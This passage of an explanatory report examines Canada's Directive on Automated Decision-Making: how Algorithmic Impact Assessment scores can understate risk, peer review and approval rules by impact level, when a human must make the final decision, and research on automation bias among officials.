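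Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, said that the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff may lack the background to judge effects on human rights. A software team may answer honestly and describe its model accurately, but not know what happens to someone whose benefit stops for two months.

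The tool makes it easy to try different answers. The older online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, showed the scores and the level on the page and kept the answers on the user's computer, where the government couldn't see them. Its instructions said people could use it as many times as they needed. A team can use this to see which safeguards would lower the risk of its design, but it could also soften its answers until the level fell. The published result would contain only the final answers, so an outsider would have to notice that one of them was too generous.

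Many answers leave room for this because the terms are vague. The impact questions offer the options "little to no", "moderate", "high" and "very high", which the 2025 text doesn't define. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticized the AIA for yes/no questions that seemed subjective and gave no opportunity to elaborate, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high. That question isn't in the 2025 text, which also has many more boxes for written explanations. The explanations help a reader judge an answer, but the points come from the option the department picks.

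The employment insurance assessment shows how much the answers depend on judgment. The department used the model to close old claims that it predicted wouldn't change, and to prioritize the rest. It estimated that a claimant wrongly put in the "no change" group would lose a median of $300 or an average of $900, and it rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact". That rating is defensible for a small overdue adjustment, but an assessor thinking of someone who had recently been out of work might have picked "moderate". The department also rated the effects as reversible, though in practice that may depend on whether the claimant learns of the mistake.

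### When the answer is unknown

The Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. But it can understate risk on the risk questions. A department that doesn't know whether its decisions can be reversed would select "reversible", the same answer as a department that had confirmed they can be.

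The 2025 text partly avoids this by adding an "unsure" or "unknown" option to a few questions, such as whether the training data contain biases or what proportion of clients the system will affect. These options may carry points. The questions on reversibility, duration and harm to rights have no such option.

The effect could be large enough to change a system's level. For the invented system with 96 points, the correct answer to six of the four-step impact questions might be the third step, worth three points. If the department doesn't know this and selects the lowest option each time, the score falls by 12 points to 84, or 49.7%. The department's lack of knowledge would then put the system at Level II, even without a deduction for mitigation.

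The instruction makes more sense at the design stage, when some details of the system are still unknown, but the Secretariat's page doesn't limit it to that stage.

### The second assessment

Departments should complete the AIA at the beginning of the design phase, so that the result can guide the safeguards they build, and again before production, to check that the answers describe the system they built. They publish the second version as the final result.

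Many questions at the design stage are about whether a department will put safeguards in place, such as testing its data for bias, creating an audit trail or consulting the people most affected. At the implementation stage, they are about whether it has done so. A department can therefore get the 15% deduction at first by promising safeguards, but should lose it later if it didn't deliver enough of them.

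The second assessment should also resolve most of the unknown answers. If the department has learned by then that an effect is hard to reverse, the score will rise and the level may too. Moving from Level II to Level III shortly before launch could mean finding new reviewers, changing who makes the final decision and getting approval from someone more senior. The team filling in the second AIA will often be the one whose launch would be delayed, so it has a reason to find that nothing has changed.

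The Secretariat suggests reviewing the AIA more often after launch when a system handles high volumes, affects many clients, operates in a quickly changing environment or is rated Level III or IV. A system that was scored too low at the start is less likely to get these more frequent reviews.

### Would two teams reach the same level?

No published study appears to have had two teams score the same system with the current AIA and compared the results. This is a serious gap because everything that depends on the level relies on it being roughly right.

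The nearest thing is a March 2023 classroom exercise with an older version of Canada's assessment (0.10.0), described in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023). Thirty-eight students from a university course on AI and society worked in teams of three or four, playing the parts of machine learning scientist, product manager and user representative. Each team had one 80-minute class, including questionnaires before and after the exercise, to complete either Canada's assessment, one from Microsoft or one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams considered a video chatbot for general use, and half a similar chatbot that interviewed job applicants.

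Filling in a form seemed to affect the students' thinking. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The students also rated machine learning experts as more responsible for dealing with the problems, and this rating rose most, by 0.42 points, among those who used Canada's form. Johnson and Heidari suggest this may be because its mitigation sections were the most detailed. However, they ran no significance tests, and with so few students per form, the differences between forms could easily be due to chance.

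Several students who used Canada's form didn't understand how the tool calculated its scores, or found them hard to interpret. One wanted to review the answers to see which alternatives would have produced a lower score. Another noticed that many mitigation questions covered only whether a procedure existed, so an in-house procedure of any quality would count. That criticism still applies to much of the 2025 text, where a department can answer "Yes" to having a documented process regardless of its quality. The Secretariat has added questions about people with disabilities in response to a separate complaint that the form neglected accessibility.

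Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot struggled more than those assessing the interviewer, particularly if they used Canada's form, because the form requires users to specify a particular use. A department assessing a general office assistant would face the same difficulty.

This is weak evidence about how departments score real systems. The students knew little about the imaginary products, worked quickly and had nothing at stake. Officials know far more about their programs but have launch dates to meet. The researchers were studying the students' thinking and didn't test whether teams with the same product reached the same level.

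Later studies of other tools give some idea of how much assessors might disagree. They use kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly raters rank items.

- *Farsight* (2024) had seven people rate the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm and a four-point scale. Agreement was barely above chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.
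- *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) had five raters with legal or AI engineering backgrounds score the benefits, risks and mitigations that 15 workshops produced. Agreement was strong, with an overall Kendall's W of 0.71.
- *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors score 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave exactly the same score 60% of the time and came within one point 96.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalized larger disagreements.

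The *Farsight* ratings are the most worrying for the AIA because severity on a four-point scale is close to what the AIA's impact questions measure. But those raters were judging a long list of hypothetical harms, without the knowledge an official would have of an actual program. The strong agreement in the brainstorming study is only limited reassurance, because Kendall's W measures whether raters put the risks in the same order. Two raters can agree on the order even if one always picks a higher number, which in the AIA could mean a higher level.

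In the security study, assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a safeguard but they had no separate item to inspect, such as an automated check or a published file. Many of the AIA's mitigation questions concern documented processes, so assessors may run into the same ambiguity, and separate evidence might help. The study also used the lower score in doubtful cases. Its scores measured the strength of protection, so this rule worked against the system under review. The AIA's instruction to choose the lowest score also works against the system on mitigation questions, but it works in the system's favour on risk questions.

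Some disagreement about individual answers would do no harm, because with 65 questions, one team's high answers would partly cancel its low ones, and a system in the middle of a band is about 20 points from either boundary. Consistently high or low answers are a bigger problem, and a department that wants a lower level has a reason to answer low. The 2025 text has nine four-step questions, including one in the system area about environmental effects. If a second team rated the invented system one step lower on all nine, the score would fall from 96 to 87, the lowest score that is clearly in Level III. One more "No" on a question worth three points would put the system at Level II.

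## What review, testing and approval must a system pass before launch?

Every system the Directive covers needs legal advice, testing and a published Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before it enters production. Systems at Level II and above also need a peer review and a Gender-based Analysis Plus. Systems at Level III and above need approval from someone more senior than the program's assistant deputy minister.

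The table lists the requirements by level. "Confirmed" means that current official guidance repeats the requirement. The other entries come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, and the last column notes the changes the Secretariat proposed in its November 2024 draft.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Status since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
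| Legal advice, testing, monitoring, recourse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Confirmed |
| AIA, published before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Confirmed |
| Peer review, published before launch | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts | Confirmed |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duty confirmed, levels as in 2023 |
| Continuity plans for an outage | None | None | Yes | Yes | Probably kept, since reviewers should receive the plans |
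| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Draft proposed training at every level |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation | Draft proposed notice at every level |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with a refusal | Individual, with a refusal | Individual, with a refusal | Draft kept this division |
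| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required | Draft kept this division |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board | Draft proposed assistant deputy minister at I and II |

### Legal advice and the first assessment

Departments must first consult their lawyers, starting at the concept stage, before they build or buy any software. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that the lawyers check whether the program has legal authority to automate the decision and to collect the personal information involved, whether the system's rules and data are relevant to the decision, and whether officials will be able to explain its output. For a visa triage model, the question of legal authority would include whether section 186.1 of the immigration statute covers machine learning at all, which is debatable.

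Licences are another reason to start early. A vendor that treats its model as a trade secret may not want the department to test it, and the department has more bargaining power before it signs the contract.

The 2023 text requires a department to consult its lawyers, but not to get their approval or publish their advice. If the lawyers doubted the department's authority and the project went ahead anyway, applicants would probably never find out.

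The provisional level from the first AIA shows the team how much review to plan for and who must approve the launch. The department's privacy office should also check whether existing privacy assessments cover the new use of personal information and whether the department must notify the federal Privacy Commissioner.

### Testing for accuracy, bias and effects on rights

The 2023 text required departments, at every impact level, to develop processes for testing a system's data and model before launch for unintended bias and other factors that might unfairly affect outcomes. A separate clause required the data to be relevant, accurate and up to date, but no clause required departments to test whether the model's output was accurate. A fraud model can wrongly flag an honest claimant even when the claimant's age, address and income are all recorded correctly.

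The 2024 draft added accuracy to the list of things to test, and the Treasury Board probably adopted the change. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues described testing for accuracy and bias as a requirement at every impact level. They cite the 2023 text, which does not require accuracy testing, so they seem to be following newer wording.

The draft also added testing for factors that might infringe human rights and freedoms. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had listed clearer human rights obligations among the aims of that review. The update seems to include monitoring for such effects after launch, but it is less certain whether the pre-launch test now covers them too. This matters because a system can be accurate, make errors at the same rate for every group, and still violate rights. For example, software could correctly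 infer applicants' religion from their travel history and pass it to an officer.

Neither the 2023 text nor the draft sets a pass mark. Suppose a department tests the invented benefit system from the last section on 10,000 honest claimants, 1,000 of whom belong to one minority community. The system wrongly flags 50 people in that community (5%) and 180 of the other 9,000 (2%). The overall error rate is 2.3%, which may look acceptable, but people in the minority community are two and a half times as likely as the other claimants to face an investigation. The department would have done the required test. Whether it had to fix the problem before launch would depend on how it interpreted "unfairly" and on general law, including human rights law.

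The Treasury Board could require each department to set and publish a maximum error rate before it tests a system. Otherwise, a team can look at the results first and then decide that they are good enough. A single limit for the whole government would be hard to set, because an error rate that is tolerable for choosing which officer reads a file first could be terrible for stopping someone's rent money.

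Outsiders often can't check the tests. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the immigration department's AIA for its system that sorts overseas visitor visa applications. The department reported that it had documented processes for testing for bias and resolving data quality problems, but repeatedly noted that many of the materials were not public.

Departments must also assess security risks during development. This process ends in a formal authority to operate, so security problems can hold up a launch even when the system is fair. For software from outside the government, reviewers should look for a supply chain risk assessment from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

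### Gender-based Analysis Plus

For systems at Level II and above, the department must carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus while it develops or modifies the system. This analysis overlaps with bias testing but covers more than the model. For example, a bias test might show that a benefit system flags men and women equally often. The analysis might still show that people who move frequently, such as those leaving a violent partner, lose their benefits because they miss the letter asking for more documents, even though the model treats them like everyone else.

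Under the 2024 draft, the analysis should assess how the system, its data and the final decision are likely to affect different groups, identify gaps in the data, and describe measures to deal with the risks. The draft recommended, but didn't require, breaking the data down by gender and other factors such as age, disability and race.

Level I systems are exempt from the analysis of harms to particular groups, and the department determines a system's level by filling in a questionnaire itself. A team that hasn't noticed a harm to one group may therefore score its system at Level I and skip the analysis that might have revealed it.

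### Who reviews the system

Peer review is the main stage at which someone outside the project examines the system. The requirement is now in clause 6.3.7, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains how to meet it. At Levels II and III, the department must consult at least one expert and publishes a single report regardless of how many it consults. At Level IV, it must consult at least two experts, who produce at least two independent reports, so any disagreement between them should be visible.

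A reviewer can come from:

- a federal, provincial or municipal institution
- a university or college
- civil society, including advocacy groups, labour unions and professional associations
- a private company or other outside organization
- a data and automation advisory board that the Secretariat specifies

Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, though the department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. They also need a security clearance if the work calls for one. The Secretariat wants both technical knowledge, such as statistics or machine learning, and ethical knowledge, such as privacy or public policy. Few people have both, so it strongly recommends using several experts at every level where review applies, though the minimum at Levels II and III is one.

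Under the 2023 text, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of having experts review the system. The draft removed that option, and the current guide doesn't offer it. This seems sensible, since a journal's referees would judge whether a paper was worth publishing and might not consider whether the department was ready to use the system on real people.

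The department chooses the reviewers and pays any fee. The Secretariat lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, along with past work on the project and personal or institutional ties. Reviewers must disclose such conflicts, and the department must assess and mitigate them or choose another reviewer. The Secretariat also advises departments to choose reviewers from outside their own organization, to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's systems, and to pay the reviewer's institution where possible.

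These precautions help, but the department, which wants to launch the system, still decides whether a conflict of interest is serious. A reviewer who hopes for more government work has a reason to be lenient even if nobody applies pressure. The Secretariat could reduce the problem by assigning reviewers from a central pool. A department can already ask the advisory board to do the review, but doesn't have to.

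### What reviewers see and check

Departments should give reviewers the AIA, the system's documentation, evidence of bias testing, the privacy assessments, and details of the model, including which alternatives the team tried. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible". If the department has removed identifying details from the data, it should work out with the reviewer whether the remaining data is enough for a proper review.

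Reviewers start by comparing the AIA answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. This may be their most useful power because, as the last section showed, a few answers that understate the risk can put a system one level too low. Moving a system from Level II to Level III also changes who must approve it and whether a human must make the final decision.

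Reviewers then look for gaps in compliance with the rest of the Directive, and examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the choice of model and the plans for running the system. They don't have to reproduce the system's results, so a reviewer may rely on the department's report that error rates were similar across groups without recalculating them from the original records.

The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It recommends starting early enough for the team to fix problems, but late enough for the reviewer to see the system that the department will actually use. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an early draft of guidance, told departments to retain an expert at the design and build stage, when the expert can still argue for a different design. By the time the system is nearly finished, the team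 has spent most of its money, and adding a warning to the user manual is much easier than rebuilding the model.

Departments had to work out much of this for themselves in the Directive's early years. According to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, the requirement arrived before the government had experience with peer review. University of Ottawa professors Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar wrote a report on the method in 2020, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat later used as a key source. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review among the Directive's challenges. Its official *Guide to peer review of automated decision systems* came out on 6 January 2025, almost five years after departments had to comply.

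### Whether an adverse review blocks a launch

An adverse review doesn't block a launch by itself. Reviewers classify problems as major or minor. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, major issues concern the validity or quality of the project and often require substantial changes before launch. But the department may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The project lead writes a response to the report, and the assistant deputy minister considers both before the system goes ahead.

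The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. According to the guide, a summary is an option when security, privacy or intellectual property limits disclosure, and the department should justify using one. The 2023 text let departments choose either form without giving a reason, and the guide's description of the current clause also mentions both.

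The choice matters because the department produces the summary, in consultation with the reviewer, and could describe a serious objection as an opportunity for improvement. Under the guide, reviewers are expected to keep the process confidential, so a reviewer who thought the summary was misleading might not feel free to say so. Departments don't have to publish their response either, though the Secretariat encourages it. If they don't, a reader may know what the reviewer recommended but not whether anyone acted on it.

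Publishing the review still gives it some influence. An assistant deputy minister may hesitate to launch a system that a named expert has publicly called unfair, especially if an applicant's lawyer could later quote the review in court. This probably works best for systems that already attract attention, because a harsh review of an obscure licensing tool might go unread.

### Three reviews of immigration systems

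The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the immigration department's visitor visa triage model in 2018. The model sorts applications by complexity and approves eligibility in some straightforward cases, leaving refusals to officers. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment puts it at Level II.

Das and colleagues describe a favourable review. The reviewers praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple branches that a person can follow. They called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". They also supported retraining the model every three months and recommended that the department monitor the settings it used for retraining. Their main reservation about the software was that, although stable, it was not very flexible.

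The reviewers also examined how the department dealt with the small share of refusals in its data. If 10% of past applications were refusals, a useless model that approved everyone would be right 90% of the time. The department used under-sampling, which means training the model on only some of the approvals so that refusals make up a larger share of the examples. The review also covered how the department drew samples to validate the model.

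The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees). The department kept its single decision trees because they were easier to explain. That was a good reason to turn down the advice, since the system affects people's applications. The case also shows the limits of a technical review, because the reviewers were looking for better predictions and the department had to weigh those against its duty to explain decisions.

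This review is a poor substitute for the one the Directive now requires. The reviewers mostly assessed the modelling, not how officers made decisions. They also did their work before the Directive took effect in 2019, and the Government of Canada acknowledges in its record for the system that the review doesn't cover all of the Directive's considerations. The reviewers couldn't have checked the department's answers in the AIA, including its rating of the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

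An April 2026 copy of the record still described only the 2018 review. The 2023 amendments gave existing systems until 25 April 2024 to meet the peer review requirement, so a newer review should exist if the requirement applied to this system.

The immigration department (IRCC) has published executive summaries of reviews for two other systems. *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* covers a system that streamlines eligibility assessments for some work permit applications. The data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the system. According to the Government of Canada, Shared Services Canada, which provides technology to other federal departments, reviewed the system that triages visitor record applications.

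All three reviewers were federal bodies outside the immigration department. The rules allow this, and federal reviewers may get security clearance and confidential data more easily. But they work for the same government, and a data science team may not be the best judge of how a wrongly delayed permit affects a family. A university ethicist or an immigration lawyers' group might have noticed different problems. Three reviews from one department can't show how often other departments use reviewers from outside the federal government.

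### Staff training

Under the 2023 text, training had to prepare employees to review, explain and oversee the system. Level II required only documentation about the system's design and functions. Level III added mandatory courses, and Level IV required recurring courses and a way to verify completion.

The draft would have made training mandatory at every level and tailored it to each person's role. At Levels III and IV, the training would have recurred and included technical subjects such as machine learning. It is uncertain whether the Treasury Board adopted this division between levels.

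Training matters even at Level II, because an officer who doesn't know what a risk flag means may treat it as proof. A manual might explain that most of the people a system flags are honest, but that helps only if the officer reads it. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft requires employees to pass a test.

### The final assessment and its publication

Privacy officials should review the second AIA before the department publishes it, which it must do in both English and French.

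Departments must publish the AIA at all four levels. Blycha and colleagues say this duty starts at Level II, but the directive's 2023 text applied it to any automated decision system, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current page makes no exception for Level I. Level I systems get no peer review, so the published AIA is often the only document that could show an outsider that the department had underestimated the risk.

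The Directive's 2023 text and the 2024 draft both require publication before launch, but neither sets a minimum interval between the two. A department could publish its AIA and peer review and start using the system on the same day. Critics could still object, but the system would already be affecting people. Neither text gives the public a right to comment on the documents or requires the department to answer. Consultations earn points in the AIA, but they usually happen earlier, with groups the department has chosen.

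A waiting period of 30 days, for example, would add little delay to a project that had taken a year or more, and would give outsiders a real chance to find mistakes. It would be more of a burden for a small change to an existing system or a tool needed quickly in an emergency, but the Treasury Board could allow exceptions for both.

### Approval and refusal

Under the 2023 text, systems at Levels I and II needed no separate approval to operate. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, and Level IV systems needed it from the Treasury Board. The 2024 draft kept the rules for Levels III and IV, so they almost certainly still apply. It proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II.

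Even if the Treasury Board didn't adopt that last change, the assistant deputy minister now has to approve the AIA and is supposed to consider any peer review before launch. In practice, this official can stop a Level I or II project. But that official is also responsible for the program that will use the system, and may have promised faster service or lower costs. A deputy head is further from the project and has to consider the whole department's reputation, but also has reasons to want the project to succeed.

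The Treasury Board is the only approver outside the department. Its members are cabinet ministers, so they can refuse a system that a department badly wants. They may also approve or refuse one for political or financial reasons that have little to do with the quality of its tests. The 2023 text sets no approval criteria for them or for deputy heads.

Few systems are likely to need the only mandatory outside approval, which applies at Level IV, partly because the mitigation deduction can lower a Level IV system to Level III. The department would then need one expert reviewer instead of two, and its own deputy head could approve the launch.

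If the Treasury Board refused approval, the system would stay out of production. The department could continue testing it, redesign it and ask again, or keep making the decisions without it. The 2023 text sets no deadline for an approval, provides no procedure for appealing a refusal, and doesn't prevent a department from resubmitting the same system. If a redesign lowered the score to Level III, the deputy head could approve the new version even though the Treasury Board had refused the original.

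Approval also covers the system as a whole, not each decision. Once a deputy head has approved a Level III system, it can contribute to thousands of refusals without further approval, unless the department changes it significantly. The approver therefore has to judge in advance how often the system will cause irreversible losses, using tests that may not have measured this.

The Secretariat oversees compliance, but neither the 2023 text nor the draft lets it veto individual launches. If the adopted clause 6.5.2 kept the draft's proposal for a compliance summary before launch, the Secretariat can spot a worrying project in time to contact the department. The draft didn't require the Secretariat to reply to the summary, or the department to wait for a reply.

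### Proposals for stronger requirements

In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, an AI governance and safety organization, called for safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. It wanted mandatory safety cases, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and scenario planning for advanced AI systems in federal institutions.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the invented benefit system, the department might have to show that no honest claimant would lose income because of a false flag. It could argue that payments continue during an investigation, that an officer contacts the claimant before stopping payments, and that tests of the payment software confirm both. A reviewer would then look for a case where the argument fails, such as a claimant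 whose phone number is out of date.

Unlike the AIA's mitigation score, a safety case doesn't let unrelated safeguards make up for a missing one, which matters when harm is irreversible. If an essential step in its argument failed, the department would have to repair that step or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

The case against adding requirements is also fairly strong. In its consultation deck for the third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recognized that departments find it hard to adapt to new rules while planning or carrying out projects, and proposed giving existing systems 12 months to comply with several of the new rules. A peer review can already take up to three months. Many of the systems the directive covers do modest work. For example, a full safety case would be excessive for the employment insurance model that put old claims in order, because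 the median loss from a mistake was $300.

Delay can hurt clients too. The online posts that Das and colleagues studied often mention weddings, job offers and parents' visits that depend on a visa decision. If a triage system speeds up those decisions, every month of extra review keeps people waiting longer. A longer file also isn't necessarily a better check, because a department could produce a safety case from a template, hire a friendly reviewer and publish a summary that few people read.

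Limiting safety cases to the most dangerous systems would answer much of this objection, but the impact levels don't identify those systems well. A rule that applied only at Level IV would miss most irreversible decisions, because irreversibility adds few points to the score. The Treasury Board could instead require a short safety case whenever a department answers "irreversible" in the AIA, and have the peer reviewer check that answer for every system from Level II up. Level I systems would need some other check, since nobody outside the department has to review them.

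## When must a human make the final decision, and how much does that protect?

At Levels I and II, software may decide a case without human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and people must also take part at specific points before it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set out these rules in the directive's 2023 text, and Blycha and colleagues still described the rule for Levels III and IV this way in November 2026.

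The impact level alone determines whether a human must make the final decision. A Level II system can therefore refuse someone without an officer seeing the file, even if the refusal is hard to reverse. The mitigation deduction can also remove the requirement for a human decision. It lowered the invented benefit system from Level III to Level II, so the department could let the software open investigations by itself.

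### Review and override duties since 2025

The 2023 text doesn't explain what people must do at the points where it requires human intervention, or how carefully the final decision-maker must check the software's output. An officer who accepted every recommendation after a glance would arguably comply.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tried to fix this in its November 2024 draft. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and be able to override them. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions.

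Another proposal, clause 6.3.3 of the draft, would require departments to document overrides, client complaints and unexpected impacts for systems at every impact level, and to use those records to find and correct problems.

The Treasury Board probably adopted the draft clause on recording overrides. Clause 6.3.3 covered data quality in the 2023 text, but Etemad cites it for keeping human authority over high-impact systems and documenting overrides. Blycha and colleagues place data validation at 6.3.4, where the draft had moved it. There is less evidence that the Treasury Board adopted the duty to review each recommendation for accuracy. Blycha and colleagues mention the points of human involvement and the final human decision, but no such review.

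Even the draft doesn't require that an officer be able to override a Level I or II decision before it takes effect. If software stops someone's benefit and an officer restores it three weeks later, the department has complied, but the person may already have missed a rent payment.

### One claim under four arrangements

Suppose a self-employed roofer hurts his back and applies for a federal income benefit. He proves his earnings with handwritten invoices, but the department trained its software mostly on pay slips. The department could divide the work in four ways:

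- The software decides alone. It compares the roofer's records with past claims and either pays or refuses him. No officer sees the file unless he complains.
- The software approves easy claims and sends the rest to officers. It can't make sense of the invoices, so an officer decides the roofer's claim. An employee with ordinary pay slips gets paid without an officer looking.
- The software advises an officer, who decides every claim. The officer sees a summary of the roofer's file and a score of 38 out of 100 for likely eligibility.
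- The software decides every claim, and an officer reviews a sample afterwards. With a 2% sample, there is a one in 50 chance that anyone checks the roofer's refusal.

| Arrangement | Who decides the roofer's claim | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | Software | Yes | No |
| Software approves easy claims, officers decide the rest | Officer | Yes | No, unless an officer also makes the approvals |
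| Software scores or summarizes for an officer | Officer | Yes | Yes, with human involvement at specific points |
| Software decides, officer reviews a sample afterwards | Software | Yes | No |

Where the 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision, it makes no exception for approvals. A department with a Level III system could still use software to pick out the easy claims, as long as an officer approved them. It is less clear whether the officer could approve 200 of them with one click, because neither the 2023 text nor the draft sets a minimum amount of attention for each file.

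Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal patterns of error that case-by-case review often misses. An officer who sees 50 refusals together may notice that 30 involve handwritten invoices, and the department can then fix the software for everyone. Officers who each see one or two of those files a week could miss the pattern. But a sample review comes too late for most of the people already refused, so it works best where the department can still remedy wrongful refusals.

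*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes between a person whose involvement is required for each decision and one who oversees the process. It defines an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene when needed to substantially reduce risk. Someone who must approve every decision but does so without real judgment doesn't qualify. The Directive requires a human in each Level III and IV decision, but whether that person also oversees the software depends on their training, time and power to disagree.

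### How an early sort shapes the outcome

Officers can treat every file they see equally and still produce unequal results if the software decides which files they see. Suppose 1,000 employees and 1,000 self-employed people are all eligible for the roofer's benefit. The software pays most of them at once, but sends 10% of the employees and 60% of the self-employed to officers. The officers ask for more documents and wrongly refuse 10% of the people sent to them from each group, usually because a document never arrives. As a result, 10 employees and 60 self-employed people are wrongly refused.

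The officers therefore refuse 10 of the employees and 60 of the self-employed. A self-employed person is six times as likely to lose a benefit they were entitled to, even though the software hasn't refused anyone and an audit of the officers would find the same refusal rate for both groups.

The gap could widen. Officers who know the software has marked a file as complex may read it more suspiciously. And if the department retrains the model on past outcomes, the 60 refusals will look like evidence that self-employed people are often ineligible.

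A human final decision does little about this, because the software has already sorted the applicants by the time the officer opens the file. The requirement for human involvement at specific points could do more if a department made the sorting one of those points, for example by having an officer check each week which kinds of applicants the software was holding back. But under the 2023 text, the department chooses the points, and it might choose only ones near the end of the process.

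The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a ruling on credit scores, which De Cooman discusses. Under the ruling, a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender bases its own decision almost exclusively on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and without the ruling a lender could avoid that restriction by having an employee sign off on the score. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, used evidence from migration and asylum systems to argue that Europe's legal definitions of automated decisions still fall short.

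Canada avoids part of this problem because the Directive covers partial automation, so a department can't escape it by adding a person. But at Levels III and IV, a department complies by having a person make the final decision, which brings back a version of the European problem. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft contains a rule like the EU court's, under which an officer who nearly always followed the score would not count as the real decision-maker.

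### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The evidence for it is strong in some settings and weak in others.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. They dropped their own answer to follow incorrect advice 143 times in the public sample (9.0%) and 20 times in the West Point sample (3.9%).

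Those rates are fairly low, but the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The officer handling the roofer's claim would see the score of 38 first, and might never form an independent view. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they overlook a problem that the software fails to flag, which is the risk when an officer relies on an incomplete summary.

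The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. In many government offices, accepting a recommendation probably takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a justification and perhaps explaining it to a supervisor.

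The evidence is more encouraging for trained officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine tested workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, on questions in which they had no stake or expertise. The four studies without such evidence all tested experts on work suited to their field. Where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

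The survey attributes this mostly to incentives, since the online workers wanted to finish as many tasks as possible. The finding suggests that a careful benefits officer would do better, but an officer with a daily quota has a similar incentive. According to the survey, automation bias may also be worse in tasks that involve predictions, because they are harder. Many government decisions require a prediction, such as whether a visitor will leave Canada when a visa expires.

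Professionals can also give a tool too little weight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk assessment tool and then drifted back toward their old habits. Because this is a field result, it may be a better guide to officials' behaviour than an online experiment. It is only partly reassuring, because a judge who disregards a tool will ignore its good advice along with the bad. The same work cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent deference.

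Ben Green made an influential case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them. He thought the policies therefore do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm easier to defend. Green wanted agencies to have to show, before using an algorithm, that it was appropriate and that their form of human oversight worked.

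The newer evidence supports a weaker version of Green's argument. Some reviewers do catch errors, particularly experts with a reason to care, so the human decision at Level III can offer some protection. But the effectiveness of human review varies too much to take for granted, and his proposed remedy fits the Directive well. The pre-launch tests in the 2023 text cover the data and the model, but not whether officers using the system make better decisions than officers without it, or notice when it is wrong. A department could test this fairly cheaply by giving a group of officers old files with a few deliberately wrong recommendations.

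### What override records can show

Once a system is running, its override rate is the most obvious sign of whether officers are thinking for themselves, but it is easy to misread. If two offices each handle 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and officers in each office override 20, both offices have an agreement rate of 98%, regardless of how many of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

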